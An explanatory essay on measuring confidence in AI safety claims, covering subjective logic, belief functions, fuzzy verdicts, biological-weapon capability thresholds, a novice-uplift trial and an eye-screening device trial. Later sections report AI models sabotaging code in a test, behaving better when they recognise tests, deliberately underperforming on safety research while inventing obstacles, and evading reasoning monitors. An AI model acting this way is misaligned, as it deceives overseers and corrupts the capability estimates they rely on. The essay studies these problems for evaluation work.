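In Herd and Heinemann's simulation, a monitor checks every frame from the car's camera. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the monitor forms an opinion from the numbers of frames with and without violations and combines it with the existing opinion by cumulative fusion. A further step moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the belief that a violation occurred. Herd and Heinemann depart from Bayesian updating here because they want any violation to lower confidence immediately.

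The penalty can be much larger than the effect of the counts. The table starts from the discounted opinion above, which has an overall probability of 91.1%. In the table, the share of belief moved equals the belief in a violation, which is 1/12 for one bad frame out of ten.

| Ten new frames | Bayesian update | Update with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| One violation | 90.7% | 83.4% |

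After the penalty, the detector would need three more sets of ten frames without a violation to return to its original level of confidence.

The simulation behaved as intended. When obstacles hid several cones and the detector missed them, belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. By the end of that drive, belief was lower than at the start, but so was uncertainty, because the monitor had collected more evidence. Belief rose in a stretch without violations. A short night drive left considerable uncertainty because it provided few frames. Herd and Heinemann present these results as graphs of individual drives and do not test whether the final confidence was accurate.

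The monitor's rules give some reason to doubt that it would be. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so confidence in it would keep rising. Confidence would also rise on an empty road, because frames with no cones count as successes. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, yet the method treats them as separate evidence. The simulator provides the position of every cone, but on a real road the monitor would need another way to identify the cones the detector had missed.

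Pooling frames from different conditions can also hide conditions in which a detector performs badly. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a different detector on street photographs and kept a separate opinion for each combination of weather and time of day. Overall, the detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65.3%, with an uncertainty of only 0.0001. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found five of 22. Assuming independent detections, the 95% Wilson interval for that result is 10% to 43%, so the pooled figure is far too high for those conditions even though the sample is small. Engineers can use the separate opinions to see where to restrict the system or collect more data, but the number of combinations grows quickly and many will have almost no data.

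### Belief functions and Dempster's rule

Subjective logic builds on belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Ordinary probability divides a total of 1 among individual outcomes. A belief function can also assign part of that total, called mass, to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them.

Suppose an assessor wants to know why the detector missed a group of cones. The possible causes are an obstacle, darkness or a labelling mistake in the test data. The assessor gives a mass of 0.5 to an obstacle, 0.3 to "an obstacle or darkness", 0.1 to a labelling mistake and 0.1 to the set of all three. Belief in an obstacle is 0.5, the mass assigned to it alone. Its plausibility is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9, all the mass compatible with it. Belief and plausibility are lower and upper bounds on its probability. Darkness has a belief of 0 and a plausibility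 of 0.4.

When the only outcomes are true and false, a belief function reduces to an opinion, with belief b and plausibility 1 − d. For the discounted opinion about the cone detector, belief is 0.860 and plausibility is 0.961. These bounds are not a credible interval for recall; for the same opinion, that interval ran from 76% to 99%.

Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. It multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and gives each product to the outcomes that the two sets share. If the sets have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict, K. The rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest:

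m(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) / (1 − K), summing over all pairs B, C whose overlap is A.

Zadeh showed that this can give a strange result when the sources disagree. His example concerned two doctors, but it also applies to the missed cones. One assessor gives a mass of 0.99 to an obstacle and 0.01 to a labelling mistake. The other gives 0.99 to darkness and 0.01 to a labelling mistake. The only cause that both consider possible is a labelling mistake, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict is 0.9999, so the rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999. The result is 1, which makes a labelling mistake certain, although both assessors thought it very unlikely.

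One reply is that the result follows from the inputs. The first assessor ruled out darkness by giving it no mass, and the second ruled out an obstacle. If both were right, only a labelling mistake would remain. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the numbers are likelihoods and the three causes start out equally probable. Herd and Burton report Jøsang's argument that the combination rule is suitable for combining constraints of this kind, and that critics have applied it to situations that need a different operation. Subjective logic therefore has several combination operations.

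Another reply is to discount the assessors first, since they are rarely infallible. If each has a 5% chance of being unreliable, the masses become 0.9405, 0.0095 and 0.05, with the last on the set of all three causes. Dempster's rule then gives 0.48 to an obstacle, 0.48 to darkness and 0.01 to a labelling mistake, and leaves 0.03 uncommitted. This result is sensible, and it differs completely from the one obtained without that small doubt. An assessor who uses the rule should therefore discount the sources and report the conflict, since a conflict near 1 means that at least one source is probably wrong.

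Other researchers have changed the rule itself, for example by treating conflict as uncertainty. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take the large number of alternatives as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory.

### Criteria without a sharp edge

A safety argument may require "adequate detection in rain" without defining "adequate". An assessor could set the limit at 90% recall, but then a detector with 89.9% would fail and a nearly identical one with 90.1% would pass. Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965 for classes with no clear boundary. An item belongs to a fuzzy set to a degree between 0 and 1, and a membership curve gives the degree for each value. Garibaldi's *The Need for Fuzzy AI* describes a medical program that assessed newborn babies' oxygen supply from blood samples. Its developers replaced sharp cut-offs with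 fuzzy rules to improve its interpretation of borderline results.

Suppose three assessors watch the cone detector work in rain and rate it 6, 7 and 9 out of 10. A lenient membership curve might give a degree of 0 to ratings of 4 or below and 1 to ratings of 8 or above, with a straight line between them. A strict curve might rise from 0 at a rating of 6 to 1 at a rating of 9.

| Curve | Degrees for ratings of 6, 7 and 9 | Average | Lowest |
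|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.50, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Strict | 0, 0.33, 1 | 0.44 | 0 |

The assessors gave the same ratings in both cases, but the verdict falls from mostly adequate to less than half adequate. The method of combining the degrees matters just as much. Taking the lowest degree treats the verdict as "all three find it adequate", while averaging lets one assessor's high rating offset another's low one. Kreinovich's *One for all and all for one* lists the lowest value and the product as the most common fuzzy versions of "and". The product under the lenient curve is 0.375. An organisation that wants to use such a verdict should therefore settle on the curve and the combining rule before it sees the ratings.

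A degree of truth of 0.75 is different from a probability of 75%. Even if recall in rain were known to be exactly 91%, "adequate" could still be true to a degree of 0.75. A 75% probability that recall is above 90% would become 100% once someone learned that recall was 91%. Degrees and probabilities also combine differently. The probability that detection is both adequate and not adequate is zero, but if a combined statement takes the lowest degree of its parts, here 0.75 and 0.25, this one is true to a degree of 0.25.

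A probabilist could instead define the number as the probability that a randomly chosen expert would call the detector adequate. The advantage is that anyone can check this probability by asking more experts. Neither the probability nor a fuzzy set determines where the boundary should be. If the verdict is used to decide whether to permit driving, someone must still choose what degree is good enough, which brings back a sharp limit.

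### Comparing a measurement with a limit

Measurement scientists have used related ideas to keep systematic error separate from random error. In *The Mathematical Theory of Evidence and Measurement Uncertainty*, Salicone represents a measurement by a random-fuzzy variable, which gives each possible value a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. To compare the measurement with a limit, Salicone divides the area under the possibility curve on each side of the limit by the total area. In one example, 7% of the area lies above an upper limit, so the item passes with a "credibility" of 0.93.

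Suppose a regulator required the cone detector to have a recall of at least 94%. An assessor judges that unrepresentative pictures could have shifted the measured 95.66% by up to 2 points in either direction, with no reason to favour any value in that range. Every recall from 93.66% to 97.66% then has a possibility of 1. Random error adds another 0.8 points on each side, where the possibility falls linearly to 0. The area under the resulting possibility curve is 4.8, of which 0.74 lies below 94%, so the credibility of a pass is 1 − 0.74/4.8 = 0.85.

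If the assessor instead treats every shift within ±2 points as equally probable and the random error as a bell curve, the probability of a pass is about 90%. The fuzzy calculation is more conservative in this case, but a credibility of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of such decisions will be right, and Salicone avoids calling it a probability. Salicone also leaves the decision rule, including any guard band, to the organisation that bears the consequences of mistakes.

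Kreinovich gives a stronger reason to separate the two kinds of error. Suppose 100 errors each lie between −1 and 1, and the result depends on their sum. The sum could be as large as 100 if every error were 1. If we assume the errors are independent and uniformly distributed, the sum has a standard deviation of only 5.8, and even a sum of 35 seems almost impossible. Kreinovich therefore recommends calculating the effect of each type of uncertainty separately and combining them only at the end. The underestimate comes from assuming independence, which probability theory does not require, so a Bayesian could also avoid it by including a shared error in the model.

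### Counterexamples to quantified confidence

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They found examples in which nine of the techniques, including an earlier method based on subjective logic, gave implausible results. Two of the others came without a worked example that the researchers could reproduce, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for the purpose.

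One example is an argument that a system is safe because its engineers have dealt with 21 hazards. A technique based on belief functions gave these results for the overall claim.

| Version of the argument | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence mostly favourable for every hazard | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Evidence strongly unfavourable for one hazard | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
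| The same unfavourable evidence, with 19 other hazards described as one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

In the second version, the technique still accepts the argument because favourable evidence about other hazards hides a serious problem. The third version describes the same system and evidence but groups the hazards differently, which reverses the result. When confidence that the engineers had identified all the hazards fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, another technique reduced confidence in a system's safety only from 90% to 86%.

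The 2026 work on compositional semantics offers a way to avoid masking. In that approach, an argument that needs every hazard under control uses conjunction, for which disbelief is

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ).

With conjunction, a disbelief of 0.1 for each of 20 hazards and 0.9 for another gives a disbelief of 0.99 in the overall claim, so the unfavourable evidence is no longer masked as it can be in an average. However, the result is still sensitive to how engineers divide the hazards. If 21 hazards each have a disbelief of 0.1, overall disbelief is 0.89, but describing 19 of them as a single hazard, again with a disbelief of 0.1, reduces it to 0.27.

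Bloomfield and Rushby consider that kind of sensitivity contrived, because an assessor's confidence in a claim should change with the claim's scope. An assessor should doubt a claim about 19 hazards more than a claim about one. But the assessor must then estimate the combined doubt by judgement, when the method was meant to calculate it.

Conjunction and cumulative fusion also assume that the pieces of evidence are independent. Herd and colleagues accept that this assumption often fails, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset and a fault in it would make them all wrong. They leave a systematic treatment of the problem to future work.

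### Whether probability is enough

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that ordinary probability can express confidence in a safety argument without belief functions. Reviewers first check the logic of the argument and look for reasons to reject each claim, and they calculate confidence only after resolving any serious objection. The strongly unfavourable evidence in the 21-hazard example would therefore stop the assessment before any calculation. This prevents the masking problem, but the protection comes from the review, which would work equally well before a calculation with belief functions.

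Their probability rules also make some assumptions about dependence easier to see. If a conclusion needs every supporting claim to be true, its doubt is at most the sum of the doubts about those claims, whether or not they are independent. With 21 claims at 99% confidence each, confidence in the conclusion is at least 79%, and it would be 81% if the claims were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this bound for general use because it gives very low confidence for large arguments. They now choose a formula according to why an argument has several supporting claims, much as in the work on compositional semantics.

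Herd and Heinemann value subjective logic because it shows how much of each claim rests on evidence and how much remains uncommitted, which is the difference between the coin toss and the unknown Swahili word. They also value it because its standard operations leave a record that auditors can follow. Its defenders do not claim that it replaces probability. A Bayesian can show the same difference with a narrow or wide distribution, though a reader may find three numbers easier to follow through a large argument.

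The two approaches give the same distribution for the cone detector's basic result, so the dispute there is about notation. It becomes substantive where the soft-computing methods depart from Bayesian updating, as they do in penalizing violations. A developer may well want one bad frame to trigger a warning, but a separate alarm could do that without changing the estimate of how often the detector fails. Combining the warning and the estimate in one number makes that number hard to interpret as either.

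Soft computing is easier to justify when assessors cannot defend a full prior or when a word such as "adequate" has no agreed boundary. Even then, assessors can use conservative Bayesian inference, which can work with a few stated beliefs, or report results for several boundaries.

### Judgement and checks against outcomes

All of these methods depend on numbers that someone must choose. For the cone detector, these numbers include the prior weight, the amount of doubt about the dataset, the strength of each step in the argument and the threshold for a violation. A fuzzy verdict depends on its membership curve, and the random-fuzzy comparison above depends on the 2-point limit for systematic error. Using probability does not remove the problem, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe the inputs to one of their own examples as "plucked from the air" and recommend varying them to see which ones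 matter.

Graydon and Holloway found no strong evidence that any of the 12 techniques gave confidence figures accurate enough for deciding whether to put a system into service. The developers of one technique asked 31 students to assess short arguments and compared their answers with its results. The results typically differed from the students' answers by 0.66 to 1.10 categories on a five-point scale, about as much as a student's answers differed when they assessed the same argument twice. But the developers had also used the students' answers to set the technique's parameters, and agreement with students does not show that a safety judgement is correct. For another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, but this is evidence only of their opinion.

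In the later Fraunhofer work, Herd, Kelly and Trapp used a simulation to check their estimates against known failure rates. They set different failure rates for eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, then simulated 5,000 trials. The estimates approached the true rates but remained more uncertain for rare conditions. This confirms that the counting works when conditions are recorded correctly and failure rates stay constant. The simulation did not test trust discounting, the penalty for violations or the combination of claims in a safety argument.

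Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether acceptable arguments for the same system give similar confidence, and whether systems with higher confidence have fewer accidents. The last check would take many years because serious accidents are rare and safety arguments are usually confidential. Trust discounting would be much easier to test, because researchers could use one dataset to calculate discounted intervals for dozens of detectors, measure each detector's recall on separately collected road images, and count how often the intervals contained that recall.

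## Deciding whether a model has reached a biological danger threshold

AI developers also rely mostly on expert judgement to decide whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can count failures as Waymo counts crashes, or build a weapon to test the model's advice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy therefore sets capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. In November 2026 the company judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher of the policy's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

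### What the threshold requires

The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Anthropic had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached CB-1. MCNAIR's outside review of Anthropic's verdict on the previous model, Mythos 5.1, describes CB-2 as the point at which a well-resourced team can use a model in place of the extremely specialised expertise that a novel weapon would require. Tests for CB-2 therefore have to measure how much a model helps people who are already experts.

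According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold used to refer to a model that could assist moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Since version 3.3 of the policy, the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but read literally, the new wording is harder to meet, because a model can greatly speed up an expert team without being able to replace its best member. Verdicts of "not crossed" from before and after the change are therefore not quite equivalent.

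### The evidence on Mythos 5.2

Developers can give a model automated tests, which a program marks, or have people try something difficult with its help. The automated tests have become less useful as scores have risen. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model scored 0.574 on a virology test with an expert baseline of 0.221. But in a trial where people made plans with its help, graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. Outscoring experts on a test evidently did not mean the model could replace them, and MCNAIR found that the later verdict on Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on exercises run with people.

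*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of such an exercise from Anthropic's system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Each team used Mythos 5.2 to work on one of two research scenarios, and graders scored the teams' reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

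Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and doing computational analysis but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered. CB-2 requires that a model be able to substitute for a leading specialist from start to finish, so the low feasibility scores matter more than the time saved.

None of these figures is an ordinary measurement. The 15 days are the graders' guess at how long the work would have taken, since nobody did it. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished without the model. The 95% Wilson interval for that share is 57% to 93%, but it assumes independent answers, and members of a team may have influenced each other. Sampling error also matters for the feasibility scores, because one successful weapon is enough to cause harm. If 16 independent teams all produced infeasible reports, up to 17% of similar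 teams could still succeed, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

Anthropic has expressed its confidence in words. In June 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 called the company's CB-2 verdict "a much less clear judgement than for previous models". The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 said the company held its September verdict on that model "with some uncertainty". A reader could take "some uncertainty" to mean a 2% or a 20% chance of being wrong, and those would justify very different precautions.

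Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but describes the method as gathering data and then going by "vibes". The scores rise with each model, and Anthropic decides whether they have risen far enough. Mowshowitz asks how high they would have had to be to cross the threshold. Unless someone sets that number beforehand, there is no decision rule, and nobody can work out how often the procedure would pass a dangerous model.

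Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden change in advance. Each new model does a little better than the last and fails in familiar ways, until somebody finds a way around the failures. For example, months after a model's release, a research group might build a tool that checks the model's claims of novelty, with no new model to prompt another assessment. This doubt applies more to future verdicts than to the November one, because Mowshowitz thinks such a modest improvement is unlikely to have crossed the threshold.

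### A randomised trial with beginners

When everyone in an exercise uses the model, evaluators cannot tell how much of the participants' performance came from the model and how much from their own skill. A randomised trial separates the two by giving the model to only some participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial on laboratory work. Its participants were beginners, so it is evidence about the lower threshold rather than CB-2.

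The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the work. The people assessing the results did not know which group each participant was in. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome.

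Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is

(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79.

The uncertainty of a ratio is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is about

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65.

The 95% interval is e^(ln 0.79 ± 1.96 × 0.65), or 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. Nearly all of the standard error comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, so the trial's precision was limited mainly by the small number of successes, nine among 153 participants.

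The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the upper limit corresponds to a rate of about 17% with AI.

### What the trial could have missed

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues sized their trial for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they had assumed. The table uses the researchers' power calculations, which start from the internet group's actual completion rate.

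| True effect of AI | Completion rate with AI | Chance that the trial finds it | Chance that the trial misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds of finishing | 12.3% | 36% | 64% |
| Triples the odds of finishing | 17.4% | 73% | 27% |

With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant difference at the 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would have required about 315 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

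"No significant difference" means that this trial could not detect a difference, not that there was none. Nor do the rates of 5.2% and 6.6% establish that AI got in the way. To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers have to say in advance how large an effect would matter, then check that the whole interval lies below that size. Here the interval excludes a tripling of the completion rate but not a doubling.

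The rest of the data suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five separate tasks. The difference was clearest in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The second comparison looks stronger but needs more caution, because attendance could have depended on which group people were randomly assigned to.

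Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks at once. It accounts for differences in skill between participants and uses results from the other tasks to inform the estimate for a task with few successes. For the core tasks, where the raw ratio was 0.79, the model's estimate is 1.32. For a typical task of this kind it is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. However, the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing the low completion rates, and five tasks are a small sample for generalising to another task.

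The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people go through the steps in order and an early lead tends to persist. It still suggests that AI helped more people get started and get further, which a count of finishers alone would not show.

### Applying the result to later models

The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and, from August 2025, GPT-5. In May 2026, METR added Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart, with a horizon several times as long as those of o3 and GPT-5. It would be rash to treat a limit of 2.62 for the 2025 models as a limit for Mythos 5.2, although progress in software may not carry over to laboratory work.

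Some of what held people back was errors by the models. In one task the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues expect specialised tools to reduce such errors. Other obstacles, such as learning manual technique, may last longer because better models would help less with them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because a beginner learns manual technique better by watching than by reading.

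The participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. They had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Hong and colleagues argue that simply using AI more does not help, because heavier users did no better at cell culture. But the odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so this null result is also consistent with a substantial effect. The researchers warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case for the most advanced models.

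Running a new trial for each model would be hard. This trial finished in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. Developers therefore have to rely on faster exercises and expert opinion, and the trial gives some indication of how accurate that opinion is. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated how many beginners would finish and, by a much larger margin, how much AI would help. Those errors were at least on the cautious side, but the planners also erred in the other direction. They expected cell culture to be hard, and more than half of the internet group managed it.

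### When danger cannot be ruled out

When the evidence is this uncertain, a developer has to decide what to do by default. According to *System card*, a summary of Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave people enough help to require the safeguards it calls ASL-3. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with those safeguards, without having to establish that the model was dangerous.

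In the novice trial, this choice could determine whether safeguards are required. Suppose safeguards are necessary if AI at least doubles the rate at which beginners finish the core tasks. A rule based on proof of danger would require safeguards only if the whole interval were above 2. Anthropic's 2025 rule would require them unless the whole interval were below 2. The interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so only Anthropic's rule would require safeguards.

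The second rule moves the burden of proof to the developer. A small, noisy trial will rarely prove danger, so it suits a developer who wants to avoid safeguards when they depend on such proof. Under the second rule, the same trial leads to safeguards, which gives that developer a reason to pay for a better one. This could be expensive, because if a model gave no help and 6.6% of people finished either way, a trial would need about 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of putting the whole interval below 2.

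The case for accepting that expense rests on how unequal the two mistakes are. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, such as blocking legitimate research. Safeguards are worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (C + H).

If the harm is 99 times the cost, safeguards are worthwhile at any probability above 1%. A null result from a small trial will seldom lower the probability to 1%.

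The "cannot rule out" rule needs a stated tolerance, because no test rules anything out completely. Without one, the assessor's strictness would determine whether every capable model fails or none does. Anthropic has since moved away from the rule. According to *Section 2*, version 3.0 of the company's policy puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall risk. A verdict held "with some uncertainty" might not have met the 2025 standard.

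Safeguards and access limits would reduce the harm if Mythos 5.2 were wrongly judged to be below the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the general public gets the same model under the name Fable, with strong biology safeguards, and that organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A team that passed the vetting could still misuse the model.

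### Weak prompting and tools

Besides small samples and human opinion, another source of uncertainty is that a test records what a model did, while the threshold is about what it can do. Poor instructions, missing tools or too little time can keep a model from showing its full ability, which assessors call under-elicitation. This error nearly always makes the model look safer than it is. If assessors try ten ways of prompting a model, the best result gives a minimum for its ability, since an eleventh way might do better.

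The Mythos 5.2 exercise probably contained some systematic error. Teams reported serious practical problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model. If all the teams used the same faulty tools, adding more teams would not reduce this error.

Safeguards can hide ability in a similar way. A model that refuses a dangerous request scores zero on it whether or not it could have answered, which is why Hong and colleagues had the safety classifiers turned off. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page also gives some biology and cybersecurity results for models without safeguards, and shows each model's scores at the highest effort setting available. These steps remove the known causes of a low score, but they cannot rule out that someone will find a better method after release.

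### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity task, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario with other models and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

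The newer models may therefore have a lower attack rate either because they are better behaved or because they are better at spotting a test. Suppose a model recognises the test in 60% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 20% of the rest. Its measured attack rate is 8%. In real use, with nothing to suggest a test, the rate could be 20%, and more test runs would not correct the underestimate.

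Assessors can count the runs in which a model mentions a test and analyse the others separately. In the example, this would recover the 20%. It works only if models write down their suspicions, which they may not do. Assessors can also make the scenario more realistic and see whether behaviour changes. The institute told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, and the attack rate did not fall. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so its moral judgments were a poor guide to its behaviour.

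When testing for a danger threshold, it is more worrying if a model performs too badly than if it behaves too well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists both possibilities among the limitations of its argument about misaligned models: they may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and they may recognise tests more often. It also lists sudden changes in ability as models grow, which is similar to Mowshowitz's worry about biology.

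### Deliberate underperformance

When a model deliberately performs worse than it can, this is usually called sandbagging. OpenAI reported a clear example in its own model GPT-6 Astra in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Employees had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as research on making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items on the tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on the others. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

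The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and it grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI did not find the exact cause. It thought the model should have openly refused many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. A refusal would also have been much easier for an assessor to handle, because it shows that the score is missing, while a poor attempt looks like a lack of ability.

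An assessor who had used only the safety description would have got a score of about 10%, however many items the test had. A second description of the same work exposed the gap. Sample size matters once the assessor compares the two descriptions, and about 490 items under each would be enough to detect a 6-point difference 80% of the time. Even then, 16% is only a minimum, since the model may have held back under both descriptions.

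A model with ethical doubts about safety research could well have similar doubts about helping a team with something that resembles a weapon. That reluctance would be welcome in ordinary use, but it would lower the model's score in a capability test, and anyone who later overcame it would have a more capable model than the assessment indicated. However, GPT-6 Astra's tasks had nothing to do with weapons, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 held back in its biology tests.

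### How well the checks work

The most common check for sandbagging is to read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 during its biology assessment and found no sandbagging. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the monitor would detect sandbagging when it occurs, which is analogous to statistical power. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is sandbagging, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to 1% if the monitor catches 80% of cases, but only to 3.6% if it catches 30%.

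Limited evidence suggests that monitors' power can be low. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's underperformance. OpenAI had also reported in September 2026 that models of this class could evade monitoring of their reasoning when testers instructed them to. It had no evidence of models hiding their reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. OpenAI concluded in its system card that auditors need techniques that do not depend on what a model writes down.

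One such technique is further training. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to restore full performance without the password. Unlike assessors of real models, the researchers knew what full performance was, because they had hidden the abilities themselves.

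*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an experiment in which one team trained some models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The second team could not reliably tell these models from the others. Further training restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less for deciding whether a model has reached a danger threshold, because if a little training raises its score past the limit, anyone who can train the model can obtain the ability, whatever caused the low score.

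## Pass or fail against a fixed limit, as for an eye-screening device

Anthropic reached its biology verdict without publishing a score that would have counted as crossing the threshold. Trials of medical devices usually fix such numbers in advance, and the trial of IDx-DR is a well-documented example. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first AI diagnostic system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to work without a clinician interpreting the images. It is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*.

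### The limits in the IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial on which the FDA based its decision. IDx, the system's maker, paid for the trial. Ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but had not been diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinic staff with four hours of training photographed each person's eyes for IDx-DR. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images with another camera, and three expert readers graded these images by majority vote without seeing IDx-DR's results. An outside company held the software so that IDx could not adjust it during the trial.

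Experts found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of the 819 people who had both an expert grading and an IDx-DR result. IDx-DR detected 173 of these cases, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 people, a specificity of 89.5%. The main analysis used a regression that gave slightly different figures, partly because the clinics had recruited extra people with high blood sugar to find enough cases.

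| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Limit in the statistical test | Higher target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

To succeed, the trial had to reject the hypotheses that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%. In practice, the lower end of each interval had to be above its limit. The planners used the higher targets to work out how many people to enrol, but Abràmoff and colleagues also list them as endpoints that the results exceeded, and the FDA calls them "performance thresholds" in its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*.

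The whole interval for specificity is above both figures. The estimate for sensitivity is above 85%, but its interval extends down to 81.8%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that IDx-DR detects more than 75% of cases but weak evidence that it detects more than 85%.

The next table shows how much the choice of rule matters for a trial with 198 cases. The probabilities are calculated assuming that IDx-DR's successes and failures are independent.

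| Rule for passing | Detected cases needed | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 80% | Chance of passing if it is 85% | Verdict on 173 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of interval above 75% | 161 | 36% | 94% | Pass |
| Estimate above 85% | 169 | 3% | 49% | Pass |
| Lower end of interval above 85% | 179 | Under 0.1% | 2% | Inconclusive |

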